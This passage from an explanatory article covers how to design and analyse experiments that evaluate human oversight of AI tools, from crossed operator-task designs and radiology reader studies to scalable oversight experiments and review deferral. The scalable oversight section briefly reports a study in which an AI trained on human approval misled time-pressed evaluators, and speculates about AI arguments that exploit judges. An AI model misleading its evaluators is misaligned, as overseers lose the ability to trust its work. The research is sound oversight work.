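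The 2020 experiment resampled operators as well as tasks. To reproduce SOMHunter's lead in 95 percent of repetitions, Rossetto and colleagues needed four to six operators per tool with 20 to 25 tasks each, or two operators with about 40 tasks. With two operators and 20 tasks per tool, roughly the size of a contest, SOMHunter came out ahead 89 percent of the time, but the difference was statistically significant only 31 percent of the time. The two tools' operators had solved 67 and 51 percent of their tasks, a much wider gap than the one between vibro and CVHunter.

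## Estimating the tool's effect and choosing the number of people and tasks

Suppose 12 operators do 24 tasks each, half with an old tool and half with a new one, and score an average of 5 points higher with the new tool. An organisation choosing between the tools needs to know whether other operators would gain about as much on other tasks. That depends on how much scores vary between people and between tasks, and on how much of this variation the study's design cancels out.

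### A trial's score as a sum

The simple sum from the first section becomes more useful when it lists the combinations separately:

score = overall mean + tool + operator + task + operator×tool + task×tool + residual

The overall mean is the average across all operators, tasks and tools. The tool term is how far a tool's average lies above or below the overall mean, so the tool effect is the difference between the two tools' terms. The operator term is positive for people who do well with either tool, and the task term is positive for easy tasks.

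The operator×tool term shows how well a tool suits a particular person. A fast typist may do better with a text search than we would expect from her general skill and the tool's general quality. The task×tool term shows how well a tool suits a particular task. A display that highlights date comparisons helps reviewers find a missing invoice from the last day of the month, but not a wrong currency. The residual is everything else, such as luck, a lapse of attention, or an operator who happens to know the subject of one task.

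To plan an experiment, an evaluator needs the standard deviation, σ, of most of these terms. The rest of this example uses scores from 0 to 100 and invented standard deviations of 15 points for operators, 6 for operator×tool, 10 for task×tool and 25 for the residual.

The operator×tool term has a standard deviation of 6 points. Each person has one such term for each tool, so people's true gains from the new tool have a standard deviation of 6 × √2, or about 8.5 points. If the average gain is 5 points, about 28 percent of operators do worse with the new tool, however many tasks they try.

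### The precision of the comparison

In a crossed design, skilled operators and easy tasks raise both tools' averages equally, so they have no effect on the difference. The variance of the estimated difference is

2σ²(operator×tool) ÷ N + 2σ²(task×tool) ÷ M + 2σ²(residual) ÷ R,

where N is the number of operators, M the number of tasks and R the number of trials per tool. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is the square root of this variance. With 12 operators, 24 tasks and 144 trials per tool, the variance is 6.0 + 8.3 + 8.7 = 23.0, and the standard error is about 4.8 points.

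When each tool has its own N operators, differences in their general skill no longer cancel, and the variance grows by 2σ²(operator) ÷ N. The table shows the effect of splitting the same 12 people into two groups of six, with each person doing all 24 tasks with one tool. It also shows the effect of doubling the number of tasks or people.

| Design | Operator | Operator×tool | Task×tool | Residual | Standard error |
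|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed, 12 operators, 24 tasks | 0 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.8 |
| 6 operators per tool, 24 tasks | 75.0 | 12.0 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 10.2 |
| 6 operators per tool, 48 tasks | 75.0 | 12.0 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 |
| 12 operators per tool, 24 tasks | 37.5 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 4.3 | 7.5 |

With separate groups, doubling the tasks hardly helps because most of the uncertainty comes from having only six people per tool. Doubling the operators takes the same number of extra trials and helps much more, but the estimate is still less precise than in the crossed design with half as many people. In the crossed design, both changes are worthwhile. Doubling the tasks would lower the standard error to 3.8, and doubling the operators would lower it to 4.0.

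These figures assume that using one tool doesn't change how people work with the next, and that the score is fairly detailed. If the evaluator records only whether the operator solved each task, the residual can be as large as 50 points, which would raise the crossed design's standard error from 4.8 to 7.0.

### Why people and tasks both count as samples

A company that tests all 12 of its reviewers doesn't need to generalize to other reviewers, so it can drop the operator×tool term. It can rarely drop the task×tool term, because next month's code changes will differ from the ones in the test.

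Many analyses drop one of these terms without such a reason. According to the abstract of *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, conventional methods for planning sample size are unsuitable when a sample of people responds to a sample of items, because they don't treat the items as a source of random variation. Medical studies often make the opposite mistake. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) notes that when researchers pool doctors' hit rates, the confidence intervals almost always reflect the number of cases but not the number of doctors.

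In the crossed example, an analysis that treated the 12 operators and 24 tasks as the only ones of interest would keep only the residual term and give a standard error of 2.9 instead of 4.8. If the tools were equally good for operators and tasks in general, this analysis would produce a significant difference about 23 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

A second team that repeats an experiment with new operators but the same tasks may reproduce a result that depends on those tasks. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends using a new sample of test items, often larger than the original.

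### How many people and tasks

An experiment has an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference if the true difference is about 2.8 times the standard error. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the usual 5 percent significance level plus 0.84 for the 80 percent chance, and is slightly higher in small samples.) The smallest difference that the crossed design with 12 operators has this chance of detecting is therefore about 13 points, compared with about 29 points for the design with six operators per tool.

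*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) advises researchers to start from the smallest difference that would matter in practice. A study planned around the difference seen in a pilot may be too small to detect a smaller but still useful one. In this example, 24 operators doing 32 tasks each would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 60 operators doing 120 tasks each, or 30 hours per person at 15 minutes a task.

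Giving each operator only some of the tasks saves much of this time. Eighty operators could each do 24 tasks from a pool of 240, so that eight people do each task, four with each tool. This design would also detect a 5-point difference, with 1,920 trials instead of 7,200. The evaluator would have to write twice as many tasks, which may be the harder part if each one contains a silent defect.

Adding operators can't make up for having too few tasks. With only 24 tasks, the standard error stays above 2.9 points however many operators take part, so the chance of detecting a 5-point difference never exceeds 41 percent.

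The standard deviations have to come from a pilot or a similar earlier study. A pilot with six people can estimate the operator×tool term only roughly, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with a larger value. Hillis and Schartz also suggest working backwards from a judgment about how widely people's true gains vary. In this example, an evaluator who expected 95 percent of operators' true gains to fall within about 17 points of the average would arrive at the standard deviation of 6.

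### Multi-reader studies in radiology

Radiologists have worked on the same problem since the 1990s. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several doctors (the readers) judge the same set of patients' images (the cases) with and without a computer aid. The readers correspond to operators and the cases to tasks.

Readers usually rate how confident they are that each patient has the disease. The standard score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Like d′, the AUC doesn't depend on how readily the reader flags cases. If the two bell curves have equal width, the AUC is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d′ ÷ √2. In that case,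 the two code-review tools with d′ values of 1.68 and 1.73 would have AUCs of about 0.88 and 0.89.

A reader's AUC depends on all of that reader's ratings together, so researchers can't score each trial separately and average the scores. Two related methods account for this.

The Obuchowski-Rockette method treats each reader's AUC, with and without the aid, as a single result:

AUC = overall mean + aid + reader + reader×aid + error

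The errors are correlated because all the readers read the same cases. If the sample contains unusually difficult cases, all the readers score lower, and averaging over more readers doesn't correct for this. The method therefore estimates how strongly errors are correlated between one reader's results in the two conditions, between two readers in the same condition, and between two readers in different conditions.

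The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method gives every case a value of its own by leaving it out. If a reader has an AUC of 0.900 on 100 cases and 0.902 without one particular patient, that patient's value is

100 × 0.900 − 99 × 0.902 = 0.702.

The value is below 0.900 because the reader found this patient harder to classify than most. Researchers calculate such a value for every reader, case and condition, then analyse the values much like ordinary scores. Hillis and Schartz note that the two methods are equivalent when the Obuchowski-Rockette analysis also estimates its errors by leaving out one case at a time.

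*Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* (Hillis, Smith and Chen, 2022) describes a third model, by Roe and Metz, which treats each confidence rating as the sum of the effects of the disease, the type of test, the reader, the case and their combinations, plus random error. The effect of one reader judging one case with one test can't be separated from random error unless the reader repeats exactly the same reading, which is uncommon because of the cost. The residual in the operator model mixes the two for the same reason.

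Hillis and Schartz illustrate how the numbers of readers and cases trade off, using a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05, a new study with five readers would need:

| The result should hold for | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| New readers and new patients | 213 |
| The same five readers and new patients | 126 |
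| New readers and the same patients | 166 |

With eight readers, 134 cases would be enough for a result that holds for new readers and patients, but even 2,000 cases would not be enough with three readers. If each kind of scan had its own readers, the study would need 20 readers instead of eight for about the same number of cases. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for a result meant to hold for other readers, and advise researchers with fewer to limit their conclusions to the readers they tested.

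FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US medical regulator, recommends this type of study for software that marks suspicious areas on images. Manufacturers should justify the numbers of readers and cases, fix the analysis in advance and report confidence intervals that allow for variation in both. The study normally compares readers using the software with the same kind of reader working unaided. If readers see a case twice, the sessions should be at least four weeks apart so that they don't remember it. The guidance allows manufacturers to include more patients with the disease than a clinic would see, but warns that this may change how readers behave.

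Five of the studies listed in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers products approved in Japan, had 10 to 44 readers and 60 to 354 cases.

### Two studies of AI aids

Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, tested an AI aid that marked suspicious areas and scored each patient from 1 to 10. The study had 61 readers from 17 countries and used scans of 360 men, 122 of whom had clinically significant cancer. Much as in the shared-out design above, each reader judged one of six sets of 60 scans, and between 8 and 11 readers judged each set. In the first session, readers had the AI for half of their scans. At least four weeks later, they read the same scans in a new order with the conditions swapped.

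| | Without AI | With AI | Improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.033 (0.018 to 0.049) |
| Hit rate | 94.3% | 96.8% | 2.5 points (1.1 to 3.9) |
| Sound cases correctly cleared | 46.7% | 50.1% | 3.4 points (0.8 to 6.0) |

The intervals come from an Obuchowski-Rockette analysis, so they account for variation in both readers and patients. The results are good evidence that similar doctors would do somewhat better with the aid on similar scans. In an exploratory comparison, AUC rose more among less experienced readers (0.053) than among experts (0.018). However, only 74 of the scans came from a hospital whose data was new to the AI, and the gain might be smaller at other hospitals.

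*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. In the study, 13 physicians read 750 images with and without software that checks for eight abnormalities, and the average AUC rose from 0.689 to 0.909 with the software. Part of this increase may have come simply from the software's display, which showed readers what to look for. The researchers didn't tell the physicians which abnormalities the software covered, although only those counted in the main analysis, so unaided readers had to consider everything. A checklist of the eight abnormalities might have produced some of the same gain. The software's maker employed some of the researchers.

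The physicians took an average of 40 seconds per image without the software and 23 seconds with it. Morisset and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 39 to 41 seconds for the average without the software. They probably got such a narrow interval by treating the 9,750 readings as independent, even though only 13 people made them. The software may well save time, but the average without it for 13 other physicians could easily fall outside that range.

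### Skill alone and skill with AI

The operator×tool term treats differences in how much people gain from a tool mainly as a source of uncertainty. Item response models, which come from educational testing, can measure these differences directly. In the simplest version, the chance that a person solves a task depends on the person's skill θ and the task's difficulty b:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

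If a person's skill equals the task's difficulty, their chance of success is 50 percent. To study a tool, researchers can add a second skill parameter for each person, κ, which replaces θ in trials with AI. Suppose Anna has a θ of 0 and a κ of 1, while Ben has a θ of 1 and a κ of 1.2. On a task with a difficulty of 0, AI raises Anna's chance from 50 to 73 percent and Ben's from 73 to 77 percent, so Anna gains more even though Ben is better both with and without AI.

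Under the model, a gain measured on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. An increase of 1 in skill raises a 50 percent chance by 23 percentage points, but a 5 percent chance by about 8 and a 95 percent chance by only 3. A tool can therefore appear to help little just because the tasks are too easy or too hard.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) applied a model of this type to 667 people who solved reasoning tasks with and without AI. After adjustment for task difficulty and individual skill, GPT-4o raised the success rate by 29 percentage points and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. People with high ability still did best with AI, but people with lower ability gained the most from it. People who were better at working out what others know and think did better with AI, but not when they worked alone.

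*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which discusses the study, cites a comparison between models of people's answers that include a separate skill for working with AI and models that don't. Including the separate skill improved the predictions by about five times the standard error. This is strong evidence that the two skills differ, but it doesn't show by how much.

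The finding gives evaluators a reason to be careful about selecting operators by how well they work without the tool, because the people who do best without it may not do best with it. However, the finding comes from people who used a chatbot to answer questions, and spotting errors in an agent's work may take a different skill. Both AI models also date from 2024.

A dozen operators are too few to learn who benefits from a tool and why, because individual results are noisy. Someone who solves half of all tasks with either tool, and does 12 with each, will appear to gain or lose at least 25 percentage points about 31 percent of the time. Riedl and Weidmann used a Bayesian model, which typically pulls such results towards the average, but an evaluator still needs many operators.

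### When the difference is not significant

The 5-point gain at the start of this section isn't statistically significant. With a standard error of 4.8, the 95 percent interval runs from about −4 to 14 points, so the new tool could be slightly worse than the old one, equally good or much better. An organisation that read the result as "no difference" might reject a tool that would improve its reviewers' scores by as much as 14 points.

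*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) reports a null result of this kind. Six readers judged scans of 100 men, 26 of whom had significant cancer. The average AUC was 0.86 without AI and 0.87 with it (p = 0.739). If the difference was exactly 0.01 before rounding, this p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.07. That interval includes the gain of 0.033 that Twilt and colleagues found, so the two results are compatible even though only one study reports a benefit.

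The smaller study's design may also have made a benefit harder to detect. Its readers used a different AI product and saw the AI's output immediately after giving their own answer, which they may have been reluctant to change. The FDA guidance recommends this order for aids meant to give a second opinion, and separate sessions for aids that readers can consult from the start.

With more elaborate models, readers can also mistake a wide interval for evidence of no effect. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* states that AI gives no benefit to people who score zero on understanding what others think. The estimated effect is −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70. If these figures are on the usual scale of item response models, an effect at the upper end would raise a 50 percent chance of success to 67 percent, so the data don't rule out a considerable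 benefit.

To show that a new tool is no worse than an old one, an evaluator has to decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, then check that the confidence interval for the difference excludes any larger loss. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biparametric MRI for Detecting Prostate Cancer* did this for a shorter scan read with AI, accepting an AUC up to 0.05 below that of the full scan. Three radiologists judged 105 men, and the AUC was 0.03 higher with the shorter scan, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.08. The difference wasn't significant, but the interval excluded a loss of 0.05. Because only three radiologists took part, the result may not hold for others.

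Showing that two tools are practically equal is harder still, because the interval has to exclude important differences in both directions. For the two invented tools, ruling out a difference of 5 points either way would take about 40 operators doing 60 tasks each, even if the average scores with the two tools were almost identical.

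## Comparing the pair with the person alone and the AI alone

Even a precise comparison of two tools doesn't show whether the operator and the AI do better together than either would alone. For example, code reviewers might make better decisions with an assistant that comments on each change, but the assistant might do better still if it approved and rejected changes by itself. To find out, an evaluator also has to test the assistant without a reviewer.

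### Three conditions and two questions

A full comparison tests the person alone, the AI alone, and the two as a pair. The AI helps if the pair does better than the person alone, and the person contributes if the pair does better than the AI alone. Complementarity means that the pair does better than either one alone.

Suppose that reviewers alone judge 75 of 100 code changes correctly, the assistant alone judges 85 correctly, and reviewers with the assistant judge 82 correctly. The assistant helps the reviewers, but the company would get three more decisions right by using the assistant alone. An experiment without the AI-alone condition would show only that reviewers made seven more correct decisions with the assistant.

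In a code review, "the AI alone" can mean that the coding agent's work goes live unchecked, or that the assistant that comments on the code decides what to accept. Comparing the pair with the unchecked work shows what review achieves, while comparing it with the assistant shows what the human reviewer adds to automatic review. This distinction doesn't arise in many experiments, because a single AI proposes an answer and the person decides whether to accept it.

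The possible gain from pairing depends on whether the person and the AI make the same mistakes. In the example, the assistant is wrong on 15 changes and the reviewers are wrong on 25. If the reviewers' mistakes include all 15 of the assistant's, choosing between the two answers can give at most 85 correct decisions. If the mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only about 4 changes, so a pair that always chose the better answer would get about 96 right. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when a question has several possible answers, a pair can also reach one that neither proposed at first.

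That paper defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property of one way of working together on a particular task and set of cases. A pair may therefore have it for billing software but not for medical software. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't distinguish a gain of half a point from one of 20 points, so evaluators should report the size of the gain and its uncertainty.

### What 106 experiments found

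*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. It includes only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. Many of these tested several versions of a tool or used several measures of performance, so the analysis covers 370 comparisons.

Because the experiments used different scales, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

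| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – when creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – when the person was better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – when the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

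On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. This loss occurred in tasks with fixed options, which made up about 85 percent of the comparisons. Most oversight decisions also have fixed options, since the operator approves, rejects or flags something. In creative tasks, such as writing a text, the pair did better than either alone, but that gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

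Pairs outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One of the experiments shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the pair 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent and the pair 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference on average.

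The average is a poor guide to how any particular tool will perform, because results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. Comparing the pair with whichever of the person and the AI scored higher is also slightly biased against the pair. If the person and the AI are both right 70 percent of the time, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the higher of the two measurements will average about 71.7 percent. A pair that is also right 70 percent of the time will then appear 1.7 points worse on average. This bias is small when either the person or the AI is clearly better than the other.

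The estimated benefit over the person alone may be too high, because the researchers found signs that experiments showing such a benefit were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Their analysis also leaves out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone.

The loss seemed to fade in the newer experiments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that the analysis found no overall gain or loss among those from 2022 and 2023. A later analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new, doesn't support the idea that the problem is disappearing (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). The pair again did better than the person alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18).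 Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether adding a person improves on the AI alone.

AI agents searched for the papers, chose which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. An AI model from another company agreed with 90 percent of the decisions based on abstracts and 83 percent of those based on full papers, and found no wrong figures in the data from 30 papers. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20, so the direction of the loss is more certain than its size.

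In the newer analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. Dividing the work is therefore promising but still needs testing.

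### Why it is hard to improve on a good AI

Pairs tend to lose when the AI is better for much the same reason that never flagging anything gives the highest accuracy when faults are rare. Suppose that each case has two possible answers, the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the operator sees its answer before making the final decision. The operator overrules a share H of the AI's wrong answers (the hit rate) and a share F of its right ones (the false-alarm rate). The pair's accuracy is then

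a + (1 − a) × H − a × F.

The operator improves on the AI only if H ÷ F is greater than a ÷ (1 − a), where H and F are the rates at which the operator overrules wrong and right answers, and a is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, the operator must overrule wrong answers at more than 3 times the rate of right ones. The ratio must exceed 19 if the AI is right 95 percent of the time, and 99 if it is right 99 percent of the time.

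Reviewers using tool A from the earlier example flagged 80 percent of faulty jobs and 20 percent of sound ones, so they were right 80 percent of the time regardless of the share of faulty jobs. With an operator who has the same rates, the pair is 5 points more accurate than an AI that is right 75 percent of the time alone, but 15 points less accurate than one that is right 95 percent of the time.

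Accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally, although one may do more harm than the other, so a reviewer can be worth having even when the pair is less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about rare but very damaging errors. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the task. In a quiz, overruling a right answer produces a wrong one, but a code reviewer who sends back sound work may only cause a delay.

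### Search with an ordinary player and without a searcher

In a search test, a useful baseline is a person with the ordinary program they would otherwise use, because comparing against a person with no tool at all would be pointless.

*The Video Browser Showdown* (Schoeffmann, Ahlström and colleagues, 2014) compared developers using their own search tools in the 2013 contest with people using an ordinary web video player. The contestants had three minutes to find a 20-second clip in a news video about an hour long, and the moderator told them which video to search. A few weeks later, 16 people, few of them computer scientists, did the ten expert tasks with the ordinary player, which had a play button and a slider. The comparison covered five of the six contest tools, leaving out one that had had technical problems.

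| | Developers with their own tools | People with an ordinary player |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 71.7 | 74.8 |
| Failed trials | 8 of 50 | 15 of 160 |
| Average time when solved | 40.5 seconds | 57.9 seconds |
| Wrong submissions per trial | 0.38 | 0.31 |

The developers were faster than the people with the player when they succeeded, but they failed more often, so their average score was slightly lower. Half of their failures came from one task, whose target was a preview that appeared several times in slightly different versions. Four of the five developers missed it. Without that task, the failure rates are 9 percent for the developers and 7 percent for the people with the player. The three best contest tools clearly beat the average person with the player.

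The two groups worked under different conditions. The developers competed in front of an audience but, unlike the other group, could start searching while the clip was still playing. With one developer per tool, Schoeffmann and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance.

The player did so well mainly because the videos were short. People usually moved the slider steadily through the video, and for most tasks their search time rose by about 1.4 seconds for each minute of video before the target. At that rate, a person would need nearly 12 hours to reach the middle of a 1,000-hour archive. An evaluator comparing a new log search with a plain text search should therefore use a realistic volume of logs, because a small sample will make the plain search look better than it is.

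Contests can also include search without a person. *Overview of the 1st International Workshop on Interactive Video Search and Exploration* (Rossetto, Awad and colleagues, 2025) describes a video search contest with two tracks, both using about 1,000 hours of video. Teams in the automatic track received the tasks in advance, and their systems had to solve them without human help. Teams in the interactive track first saw their tasks at the workshop, where a person using a search system had five minutes for each. The overview appeared before the live session, so its results cover only the automatic track.

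Two automatic systems found all ten scenes described in text and usually ranked the right one first. On tasks that easy, adding a person could save time but could not increase the number solved. Questions about videos left more room for improvement, since the best systems answered seven of ten. No system answered the other three:

- For a question about a radio station, every team's system found the right video, and some even produced a partial transcript containing the station's call sign, but none gave it as the answer.
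- Some systems found a small flag that was visible only briefly and named its colours, but they did not identify where it came from.
- Asked how many different aerial shots a video contained, all the systems found the video and gave far too low a number.

A person could probably have corrected at least the count by watching the video. These failures suggest that people could still help when the system has found the material but misread it. To measure how much, the organisers would have to give both tracks the same tasks, or equally difficult ones, and report how long the automatic systems took.

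### Judges who know less than the AI

Once an AI is better at a task than any available expert, nobody can write a reliable answer key, so an evaluator can't tell whether a person has judged the AI correctly. Researchers therefore use tasks with known answers and put the judge at a disadvantage to the AI by recruiting people without the relevant expertise, withholding some of the material or imposing a short time limit. These experiments are part of scalable oversight, the research on ways to let people check AI systems more capable than themselves.

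Bowman and colleagues (2022) used a method called sandwiching, in which the AI is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts who know the answers. Participants answered difficult questions while talking to a language model. The pairs did better than either the people or the model alone, an encouraging case of complementarity. Bowman and colleagues suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

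Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and propose a simpler explanation, which is that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy can beat both the person alone and the model alone, but only while people know things that the model doesn't. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, which fits this explanation. However, harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove it.

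Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) withheld material from the judge by asking questions about long reading passages that the judge could not see. In a debate, two experts who had read the passage argued for opposite answers. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard a single expert, who argued for the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

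Always trusting a consultant of this kind gives the right answer only half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. A real AI system that chooses its own answer may be right far more often. A judge who always accepted its answer would then do well, so an oversight method has to beat that strategy to be worth using.

Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training an AI on human approval led it to mislead evaluators more often when they had little time to judge its work. A measured hit rate may therefore no longer apply after a developer retrains the AI, even if the operators, the interface and the time limit stay the same.

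Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could do better than simply trusting an AI that is usually right. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then talked to GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, and could change their answer. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

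Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55 percent to 71 percent, but the model alone was right 75 percent of the time. The chance of a bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

In the study, the model's direct answer was wrong in 192 trials and right in 576. Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192, a hit rate of 37.5 percent. Their overall accuracy of 71 percent implies that they gave the wrong answer in about 103 of the 576, a false-alarm rate of about 18 percent. Their hit rate was about twice their false-alarm rate, but it had to be more than three times as high for them to be more accurate than the model.

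Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although its direct answer had been wrong. In 40, participants drew out a contradiction, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. The other 12 included apparent slips and cases where the participant had learned nothing useful.

Half of the participants had to read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They did better than the others when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, but the benefit was not significant. Their probability estimates were also less accurate by a standard measure. Reading the arguments seems to have made people more sceptical without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

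### Lack of time and lack of ability

These experiments can inform the oversight of very capable AI only if a judge who is short of time or information fails in the same way as one who is less capable than the AI. However, a reviewer who misses a fault in five minutes might find it in an hour, and a judge who can't see a passage could check the answer by reading it, but someone who doesn't understand a proof may read every line for a week and still not know whether it is right.

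A method that works for hurried judges may fail for outmatched ones. A tool that highlights the changed lines or quotes the decisive sentence can help a hurried judge a great deal, because the judge will immediately understand what it shows. An outmatched judge needs a way to break a question that is too difficult into smaller ones that he or she can answer, or a reliable reason to trust somebody else's answer.

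Time and ability can partly replace each other. Someone who can't follow a medical argument today might be able to after a year of study, so a lack of knowledge is sometimes a lack of time. But an organisation that has to approve thousands of actions a day can't wait for an hour of checking or a year of study. The analogy between lacking time and lacking ability is strongest for faults that people could find with enough effort, and weakest for those they couldn't recognise even with help.

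An experimenter can test whether lack of time is the main limit by giving separate groups different amounts of time. If people catch 30 percent of errors in five minutes, 60 percent in twenty and 90 percent in an hour, they mainly lack time. If the figures are 30, 35 and 35 percent, more time won't help much, and the experiment better imitates the situation of an outmatched judge. When the experiment withholds material instead, the experimenter can show some judges the whole passage. If they still can't answer, lack of access was not their only problem.

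The experiment with law, medicine and Lojban is closer to the outmatched case, because participants' main handicap was a lack of knowledge. They took a median of about seven minutes per question. In another study, Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers from GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, and let them research the questions online. Some people also received guidance from the model on how to check its claims, but this gave them no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. More opportunity to check answers therefore does not always improve people's judgment, particularly when they look for evidence that supports an answer they have already seen.

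None of these designs reproduces every difficulty of overseeing a more capable system. Judges in an experiment usually face short questions with a definite answer, and an expert can explain the mistake afterwards. A very capable AI might produce work whose faults appear only months later, or use arguments that exploit a judge's weaknesses better than present models can. Failure with a weakened judge is therefore stronger evidence against a method than success is in its favor. A method that can't help people catch the errors of a 2023 chatbot is unlikely to work better against a system that makes subtler ones.

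### How much human work a given reliability takes

An organisation may be able to let an AI agent handle the cases the agent is confident about and send only the others to a reviewer. The useful measure is then the share of cases that people must review to reach a set level of reliability.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, apply this measure to audits of medical records. An agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also states its confidence as a percentage. If the confidence is below a cut-off, the case goes to a reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

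(1 − r) × q + r × h,

where r is the share of cases that go to review, q is the share of unreviewed cases that the agent gets right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

The researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 cases. They used half of the cases to choose each system's cut-off and the other half to check whether it met a target of 76 percent reliability. Nobody actually reviewed the cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of them right. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate without review, but one needed much more human work:

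| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on unreviewed cases | 78% | 84% |
| Reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The difference comes from the accuracy on unreviewed cases, which can be calculated from the formula. Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted whether its answer was right, so fewer of its mistakes went unreviewed. If each review takes 15 minutes, 10,000 audits require 980 hours of human work with GPT-5.4 and 740 with Claude Sonnet 5. The true difference could be larger or smaller, because the measure counts cases rather than minutes and uncertain cases may take longer to review.

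The two review shares are larger than 76 percent reliability requires, because both systems went well above that target. Chatrath and colleagues aimed 5 points above it when choosing the cut-offs, to allow for chance. The cut-offs could also move only in steps, since each system used a limited number of confidence values. The steps can distort comparisons between systems. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate without review, and Qwen's confidence better predicted its mistakes. Yet Qwen needed review for 61.9 percent of cases and MiniMax for 33.9 percent, because Qwen's nearest usable cut-off took it 11 points above the target. The researchers therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

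The assumed 90 percent accuracy of reviewers matters even more. Reviewers get the cases the agent found difficult, which may be difficult for people too. They may also accept the agent's verdict too readily if they see it. If they got only 70 percent of these cases right, reliability would fall to about 80 percent with Claude Sonnet 5 and to 75 percent with GPT-5.4, which would then miss the target. A timed test could measure reviewers' accuracy instead of assuming it, if the operators judge the cases that fall below the cut-off and have as much time as they would at work.

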